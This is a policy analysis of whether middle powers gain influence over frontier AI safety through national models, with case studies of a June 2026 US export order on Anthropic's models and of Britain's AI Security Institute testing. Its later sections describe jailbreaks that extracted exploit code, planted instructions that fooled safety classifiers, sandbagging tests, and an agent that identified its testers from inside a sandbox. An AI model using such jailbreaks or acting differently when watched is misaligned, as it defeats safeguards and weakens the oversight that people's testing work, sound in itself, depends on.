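# Whether middle powers gain safety influence by building national frontier models

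## Middle powers, national models and what counts as safety influence

In AI, a middle power is a country or bloc that has influence over markets or rule-making but hosts no independent company at the leading edge. In practice, the term covers countries outside the United States and China. Many of their governments now pursue "sovereign AI", meaning they try to control some of the AI models, computing, data or rules they depend on. Chatham House counts dozens of countries with sovereign AI strategies, which its paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents as a way for a country to shape and use AI in its own interest. Part of the spending on these strategies goes to national models, which are general-purpose AI models that a domestic organisation trains with state money, computing or backing.

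*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons governments spend money on national models: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value, getting models that fit local language and law, and gaining a stronger position when countries write international rules. Governments may hope that this stronger position will also help with safety. A few foreign companies build the most capable models, and one of those models could help a criminal break into a power grid in another country. A government may therefore want safety influence, meaning the ability to change how such companies test, safeguard, release or report on their models. The question is whether building a national model gives a government any of that influence.

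In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it "untenable" to suppose that middle powers can substantially influence the most advanced AI in the United States and China. Leicht would rather safety advocates in middle powers work on how AI is used in their own countries.

### Who builds frontier models, and with what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can fall behind the frontier within months as more capable ones appear. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that these companies are few and based in two countries.

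Computing is the clearest reason. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers often base thresholds for legal duties on training compute because developers can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

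Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving some 18% for everyone else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the two leaders' shares at 75% and 15%, which leaves 10%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so if a country makes one large purchase of chips and then stops, its share will shrink.

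Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a unit of comparison. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. The European Union's €20 billion investment in AI computing, a figure that Chatham House cites, is perhaps half that amount.

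AI investment and skilled staff are concentrated in the same places. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. A company with the best model earns the most from it, buys more chips, and can offer researchers salaries that no university or ministry will match. Britain's experience shows how hard it is to keep successful companies and skilled staff. DeepMind grew out of the British research system, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. According to Chatham House, a steady stream of AI specialists then left for the United States or quit academia for industry.

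Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. American export controls, which require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners, also restrict the chips they can buy. Yet Chinese companies publish models only months behind the American leaders, which is fair evidence for the view that a middle power could approach the frontier on a modest budget. But China's resources are modest only in comparison with America's. China has a tenth of the world's computing, which is more than half as much as all countries other than the United States and China have combined.

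Most middle powers would also rely on American technology to build their models. American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Both stages are chokepoints because they have so few suppliers that anyone who withholds the product stops everyone downstream. CSET observes that the United States can use chips, cloud services and models to keep allies closely tied to it even as they work towards autonomy.

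### What governments buy under the name of sovereignty

Definitions of a middle power differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines middle powers by their position in the AI economy. They host no frontier developer, so they cannot regulate a model during its development, but their market, regional standing or rules give them some influence over what developers must demonstrate. Tanner and colleagues rank countries across the whole chain from minerals to applications, and put the European Union in the top group with the United States and China. The narrower test of whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer is more useful for judging safety influence, because the Union has leading firms in many parts of the chain but still has to deal with foreign companies when it wants a frontier model tested.

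The definition includes the word "independent" because of cases like Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the countries where AI firms have their headquarters from the countries where the work takes place. For instance, Swiss-headquartered companies account for nine positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its work establishes government control by itself.

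"Sovereign AI" is an even looser term. CSET says that people define it so differently that it is hard to discuss productively. It proposes the term "partial sovereignty", because a country may have sovereignty over some layers of the technology but not others. When assessing safety influence, it helps to distinguish three things a country might buy.

Middle powers can invest in models, computing, and the capacity to test and regulate AI. India, for example, backs models for its many languages, and Singapore has SEA-LION, a family of models built for Southeast Asia. Investment in computing means data centres on national soil, which a foreign company may own and which almost always run on foreign chips. The capacity to test and regulate includes safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to block a release. Much of the institutes'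 value depends on pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it.

A government can fund any of these without the others. Since 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring the cyber skills of frontier models built in other countries. If a developer changes a safeguard after such a test, the credit belongs to the testers, and a national model that the same government funds may have played no part in the change.

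Sovereignty in the usual sense also does not imply influence over anyone else. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) expresses it as a formula, S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where D, C, M and N stand for a country's control over data, computing, models and norms, and the weights reflect its priorities. A country could reach the maximum on all four and still have no effect on what OpenAI releases.

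### Four routes from a national model to influence

Building expertise is the least ambitious route to safety influence. A state pays a domestic team to train a large model, and the engineers learn how training runs go wrong, which tests are easy to game and how much a safeguard reduces a model's speed or usefulness. Some of them advise the government or join it, so officials can tell what a developer's safety report leaves out. When they ask about the omissions, the developer cannot dismiss their questions, so it tests or discloses more.

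For this to work, the engineers must join the government and stay, despite higher pay in industry. They need experience with models close enough in scale to the frontier for their judgement to carry over. They also need access to the models they assess, since even experts can learn little from a press release. A government could gain much the same skill more cheaply by hiring people who have worked at frontier developers, or by letting its researchers practise on models that others have published. These staff would lack first-hand knowledge of training a large model from scratch, which is a real loss, though it is hard to say how much of a tester's work depends on it.

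The second route is bargaining. A country has leverage when it can give or withhold something that a developer or its home government wants enough to make concessions for. Its outside option is what it can use if someone refuses it a foreign model, and the better that option, the less harm a refusal does. Suppose a government wants to examine each new model before its hospitals and ministries adopt it. The developer can ignore the request if those services would collapse without its product, but if a domestic model would do nearly as well, the government can insist and, if necessary, reject the foreign model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers need enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

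However, an outside option, which makes it easier for a country to refuse a developer's model, gives the country leverage only if the developer wants its customers, electricity, chip-making equipment or goodwill. A country that refuses a dangerous model also remains exposed to what others do with it. An outside option should therefore help a country more in negotiating the terms on which it uses a model than in influencing whether the model is released.

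The third possibility is that a national model gets a country a seat in negotiations, which is closest to the motives Tanner and colleagues found among governments. A country with its own developer would count as a participant in the field, so other governments and companies would invite it to the meetings where they settle standards. Its delegates would then get a testing requirement into the text, and developers would comply. Each step can fail. Hosts may invite countries for their markets or diplomatic standing, regardless of their models. The text may not be binding. The delegates may also not want the safety requirement, especially if their government has invested in a company that would have to meet it.

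Finally, a national developer might demonstrate safer practice. It could weaken the excuse that such care is unaffordable by running stricter tests and publishing the methods and costs. Frontier developers might copy it, or regulators elsewhere might require them to. The model must be capable enough for the lesson to transfer, because a safeguard that works on a weak model may fail on one that can plan a cyberattack. Many national programmes also publish their models for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who does this can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo the model's trained refusals with little effort. Such a developer can still set an example in testing and documentation, but hardly in controlling misuse.

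### Competition from free models

A more immediate difficulty for the bargaining route is that open-weight models already give every country an outside option, and the best of them are good. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters, or "weights", and run the models without the developer's permission.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored models on an index that combines many tests. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368, and an earlier Claude had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow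 between releases; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other tests give wider gaps. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models at cyber tasks. AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. The tests differ, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened again. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones, which suggests why estimates vary. Three months therefore probably understates Kimi's lag, and governments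 are likely to care most about the lag in cyber.

A country that loses access to a foreign frontier model can fall back on its national model or the best open-weight model, whichever is better. The national model therefore improves the country's position only if it is worth more than the open-weight model after running costs, and only by the difference. A national model one year behind the frontier would be about nine months behind Kimi on Raschka's measure. In a dispute with Anthropic or OpenAI, it would add nothing to the country's threat to leave, because the developer already knows that the country can download Kimi. A national model that did beat Kimi would have to keep beating Kimi's successors. Trying to match the frontier would require an allied project costing roughly $500 billion, according to an estimate by Leicht that Tom Reed reports.

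A national model may still handle Korean contracts or Hindi medical records better than a Chinese model that scores higher on general tests, and some ministries will not put Chinese software in sensitive systems however well it scores. Future supply is a more serious worry. Nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded, but Moonshot and Z.ai could stop publishing new ones, or Beijing could make them stop. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models much better than reliance on foreign closed ones, but still counts it as dependence. A team that can train a large model is insurance against losing access to new ones. That is a reason to maintain the skill, but it gives a country little basis for demanding anything from a frontier developer this year.

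Governments also need hardware to run open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even when compressed, its weights occupy about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold, as 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Serving a whole civil service takes a data centre. When governments spend in the name of sovereignty, buying computing capacity may therefore strengthen their outside option more than buying a national model.

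### Five questions for any claim of influence

Governments and companies both like to announce partnerships, and "influence" can be used loosely enough to include a publicity event with a chief executive. Five questions narrow the term to things an outsider can check.

1. Does the country see models before release?
2. Does it learn what the public does not?
3. Has a developer changed its conduct as a result?
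4. Can the country delay or forbid a release?
5. Does any of this survive an objection from Washington?

Early access is worth asking about because developers give it at their own discretion. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, ORF Middle East, a think tank, pointed out that foreign institutions could not compel a private American company to give them access. Access can also be shallow. A tester who gets the same product as paying customers a week early may learn little that customers won't soon discover themselves. A tester who sees the model without its safeguards, or the developer's internal test results, learns far more, so knowledge needs a separate question.

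Only the question about conduct matches the definition of safety influence, and answering it requires a specific change, such as a safeguard the developer added, a test it repeated or a release it postponed. A country may have legal power over a developer without being able to persuade it, or the reverse. The reach of legal power also needs checking, because a government that can keep a model off its own market usually cannot keep it off other countries' markets.

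The US government matters here because most frontier developers are American companies subject to American law. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the United States directed a leading developer to apply for licences before releasing its most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in America. An arrangement that depends on a company's goodwill can end abruptly if the company's government forbids it.

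### The problem of attribution

Suppose a middle power's testers find that a new model is better at breaking into networks than its developer had thought, and the developer adds a safeguard and releases the model two weeks late. This would suggest a yes to the third question, but it shows influence only if the developer would have acted differently without the foreign testers. Its own staff may have found the same flaw and planned the same fix, or an American agency or a large customer may have raised it. Only people inside the company are in a position to know what it would have done. Their word is some evidence, but a company that hopes for friendly regulation has a motive to credit its regulators.

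Even if the testers did cause the delay, it is still unclear why they had access. The country may have earned respect by building a national model, or the developer may have wanted access to its market, feared its laws, or known the testers from earlier jobs. These explanations are hard to separate because countries that can afford to train large models also tend to have good universities, rich customers and experienced diplomats.

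Dates help a little in judging whether a national model brought a country influence, because the model cannot explain access the country had before it existed. A precise match between what a government asked for and what a developer then did also helps a little, especially if nobody else was asking. Comparing countries helps most. If a country without a significant national model gets early access and a country with an expensive one does not, the model is probably not what secures access. With so few countries to compare, this evidence falls well short of proof. The absence of a public example counts against a claim of influence but does not settle it, because testers often work under confidentiality agreements and a developer may quietly fix what they report.

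## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

For 18 days in June 2026, American export controls barred foreigners everywhere from using two of the world's most capable AI models. Some of the allies who lost access had their own AI developers, and one had the best-known safety institute outside the United States. The episode is therefore a rare test of whether having a developer or a safety institute gave allies any influence over the US government.

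### From release to recall

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who defend networks and people who break into them. When Anthropic unveiled the first one in April, only governments and a limited group of organisations could use it (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Anthropic widened the group less than two weeks before the cut-off (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Organisations in "more than 15 countries", including power, water and healthcare providers, were using Mythos to scan their own systems, according to a company statement cited in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (Rose, Rinke and Payne).

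On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in America. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter came with a threat of criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included. Its other models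 stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.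 Anthropic had an interest in that result, though outsiders could repeat the test on the public models. The company was also in a feud with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it earlier in the year, and some observers suspected that the order was further punishment.

The government lifted the controls in stages. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Mythos access for partners abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists cyber defenders from partner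 countries among those the order had shut out. These defenders had been using Mythos to protect hospitals and water systems, and they had to wait longer to regain access than Fable subscribers did.

OpenAI faced a similar limit, though it received no such letter. On 26 June it announced that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) names the model as GPT-5.6. Winter-Levy writes that the government "barred" a public release, while OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. Both descriptions may be fair, since a company that has just seen its closest rival lose its main product overnight doesn't need a formal order to comply. The government later dropped this restriction as well.

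### Export law and a running service

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter. American export rules normally work through published lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. With an is-informed letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security instead notifies one company privately that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

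The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the use of the second provision odd, because the order applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

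The idea that using a model counts as exporting it was more novel. When an engineer in Lyon sends Fable a question, the model runs on a server that Anthropic controls, and the engineer receives only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill to extend export control law to remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

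One argument for the government's reading is that access to a model can leak the technology behind it, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. But *Harvard Law Review* replies that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a different basis, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would support a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on every answer, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them, which was the point the two sides disputed. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

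For allied governments, the procedure was a bigger problem than the doctrine, because they had no published draft to comment on and no published standard they could show they met. The order also affected users faster than a chip control does. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that the legal authorities had developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item. If Washington refuses a licence for chips, the buyer keeps the chips it already has, whereas a hospital that uses a model over the internet loses the model as soon as its access is cut off.

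### What the allies asked for

Britain was the first to seek an exemption. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) describes Downing Street officials phoning people across the American administration to ask for one. A source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In a *New York Post* story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), an administration official said that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", and that the aim was to make the models safe for users everywhere. That argument has some force, since a broken safeguard also affects users in London. Both sources were anonymous, but they were right. Britain got no exemption and regained access to Fable on the same day as everyone else.

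President Emmanuel Macron had a more prominent platform because France was hosting that week's G7 summit. He told reporters he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. Newsday (2026) reports that Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and warned that American AI firms could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

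Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes the French plan to seek access through "trusted partners". Diplomats told Bloomberg that delegations had raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and that the partners could be countries or companies. Publicly, the White House said only that it had an open line to its allies and would keep addressing its security concerns. An exemption issued nine days later also used the phrase "trusted partners", but it covered American organisations.

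Others protested but are not reported to have sought a national exemption. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", in the words of a Euronews (2026) headline. The European Union had already been seeking access to Mythos to study it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because so many services relied on one provider.

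### Whether national assets made a difference

France has Mistral, which Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) calls the EU's most credible AI contender. Canada has Cohere, and Japan has Sakana AI. The heads of all three companies attended the G7 lunch on 17 June with the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is decent evidence that a domestic developer can get into such meetings. Cohere's Aidan Gomez reported that there were several proposals for joint governance and a consensus that "we need something". However, none of the three countries regained access to Fable or Mythos early.

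Britain's AI Security Institute is a harder test because it had a direct link to Anthropic. Anthropic's statement of 12 June lists the institute, the US government and several private organisations among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Britain therefore had access before release, and its expertise was relevant to the safeguard in dispute, but it received no exemption. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that by September the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the British institute tested them.

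The June order affected all foreign countries alike, so it can't show which of their national assets were more useful. City AM reports that the original intention was to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them, and no ally's computing power or models could have addressed that concern. A lasting restriction might sort countries into tiers, as the chip rule that the Trump administration rescinded had done. Woodward and Rogoyski describe that rule as giving eighteen close allies preferential access and capping imports of computing power for most other countries. Under such a scheme, a national asset might help a country bargain for a higher tier, but the June order provides no example of this happening.

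### What the developers' own government can obtain

The American government got more from Anthropic in those 18 days than most middle powers could expect in years. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff to work with official testers, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

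This meets the definition of safety influence. The change is also easier than usual to attribute to the order, because the classifier targets the exact behaviour that the government had complained about. But the gain in safety may have been small. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, an attacker lost little when Fable stopped doing them. Some of the promises also extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so they can't all be attributed to the order.

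Washington's formal powers over model releases are modest. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before release. According to the trade publication Compliance Week, the order also provides for a classified test of cyber capability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, but it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later, under a different law.

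The next step was also voluntary. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a set of commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House announced these dates on 3 December, so it is too early to know how thorough the audits will be.

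A middle power could ask the same companies for the same promises, but it could not threaten the same consequences if they refused. Since June, American developers have known that their government can stop a product worldwide within hours, even on doubtful legal grounds, so a voluntary commitment to that government has some of the force of an order. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. The arrangement also has drawbacks for safety. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants a statutory process grounded in technical facts, and the June letter came without published criteria or, at first, written evidence of the jailbreak.

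### National models or secure access

Many politicians concluded that their countries must build their own AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban showed the need for "sovereign AI capability". Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called for greater European digital autonomy. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to team up with Canada, Britain and other middle powers. Calls for a joint laboratory are based on the same idea.

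Satellite navigation is the best precedent for building a national model. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because an owner's assurances are never fully credible. They consider the problem worse for AI because private firms with their own legal obligations control the product.

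But a navigation system like Galileo stays useful for years once it matches GPS, while a model that matches the frontier can fall behind in months. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves estimate that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They conclude that only a handful of states can train at the leaders' pace, and that a government should seek control over where models run, how organisations deploy them and who governs the data. Their strategy also includes negotiated access guarantees, open-weight models as a hedge, pooled regional capability, investment in talent and basic cyber resilience.

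The details of the June order further weaken the case for a national model. A British firm that lost Fable could switch the same day to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Kimi, so a British model would have reduced the loss only if it had been better than all of these. It would have been much more useful if the United States had cut off every American model and China had stopped its companies from publishing theirs, and since June a wider American cut-off no longer seems far-fetched.

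Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the claim that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response to one. The motive matters for predicting the next case, though it makes little difference to a hospital whose software has stopped working. If the order was a clumsy attempt to withdraw a product over security concerns, allies need an agreed procedure for such withdrawals more than they need a rival model.

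A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable running because, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, the law required the withdrawal. The supplier had not failed and could not restore access. Secure access would need a guarantee from the American government, which would want a reason to give one. One reason is commercial. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the order damaged the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. CEPA, a think tank, says that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers and that cheap Chinese open-weight models are readily available. Rozenshtein thought at the time that fear of shaking confidence in the American industry would push the government to settle quickly. If that fear did hasten the reversal, the pressure came from paying customers, whether or not their countries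 had trained a model. Winter-Levy points instead to a country's position in the AI supply chain, which could make Washington reluctant to cut it off at all.

Neither remedy would have given an ally a say in the safety decision. Hundreds of millions of people were using Fable, but American officials and companies decided whether the jailbreak was serious, what fix would be enough and when the model could return. An ally with guaranteed access would have had to choose in those weeks between using a model that the US government considered unsafe and switching it off on that government's word. To decide for itself, it would have needed testers who could examine the safeguards and the Amazon report, and the authority to act on what they found.

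## The United Kingdom: testing other countries' models

Among American allies, Britain comes closest to having testers who could have judged the June dispute for themselves. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from the leading American developers before release, although Britain has no frontier model to offer in return. The institute cannot force a developer to share a model or to act on its findings. Its record is therefore a fairly good test of how much influence a country can get from expertise alone.

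### A testing body without legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had launched earlier that year with £100 million. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the science ministry, so its staff are civil servants who answer to ministers.

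By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with drawing top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. But its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has since left and co-founded an organisation called Resolution.

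Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Its current budget is less clear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives a figure of £500 million from the latest Budget, but that money also pays for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

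Developers cooperate with AISI voluntarily. The institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute already had access to recent core frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that such cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access to new models, disclose incidents, or act when the institute's view of a risk differs from their own.

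### From access to report

A pre-deployment test begins when a developer agrees to share a model. The developer chooses which version to share, how long testers can use it and how much to explain about the safeguards. Testers can measure what the model can do on a version without safeguards, and how well the safeguards hold on the finished product. OpenAI has also let British testers read reasoning that customers never see, from the system that monitors its models for dangerous requests.

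The testers then measure dangerous abilities. AISI's early work covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous behaviour, and safeguards. It runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that it wrote and published for anyone to use. In one type of cyber test, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. AISI also simulates whole attacks, which require many steps in the right order. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. The simulations are more relevant to people who defend networks, because a real break-in usually takes more than one step.

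Specialists test safeguards by trying to jailbreak the model and recording how much effort it takes. The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Models may behave differently during testing, so AISI looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. In an experiment published in April 2026, its researchers put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of their research. A model that can recognise who is testing it might behave well only during the test, so reassuring results should be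 treated with some caution.

After testing, the institute reports its findings to the developer, who can fix a flaw, dispute it or release the model anyway. The developer does not have to let the testers check the fix. The testers may also have little time. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week OpenAI released it, although the company itself rated the model's cyber capability "critical". Testing may have started earlier, but if a serious flaw had turned up that week, OpenAI alone would have decided whether to delay the release. British ministers could have warned the public, but OpenAI might then have shared less next time.

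### Changes that developers credit to the institute

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described what government testing had changed, and the AI Security Institute welcomed their accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

Anthropic gave British and American government testers repeated access to the classifiers that guard its models against misuse for biological weapons. The testers found that planted instructions could fool an early version of the classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also devised a universal jailbreak, one that works on many dangerous requests, which disguised the content of the conversation. Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not just that technique.

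The restructuring is good evidence of safety influence, because a company is unlikely to redesign a system over a finding it considers trivial. But Anthropic's own staff and paid outsiders were also attacking the same filters, so they might have found the weakness later. Anthropic also credited the two governments' testers together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change was due to Britain.

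OpenAI reported that from May 2025 AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement and further training for its classifiers. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also according to OpenAI, found more alarming flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed those within one business day. OpenAI evidently did not depend on British testers, since American ones can bring about the same sort of change. But the number of British reports suggests that AISI was finding weaknesses that OpenAI had missed.

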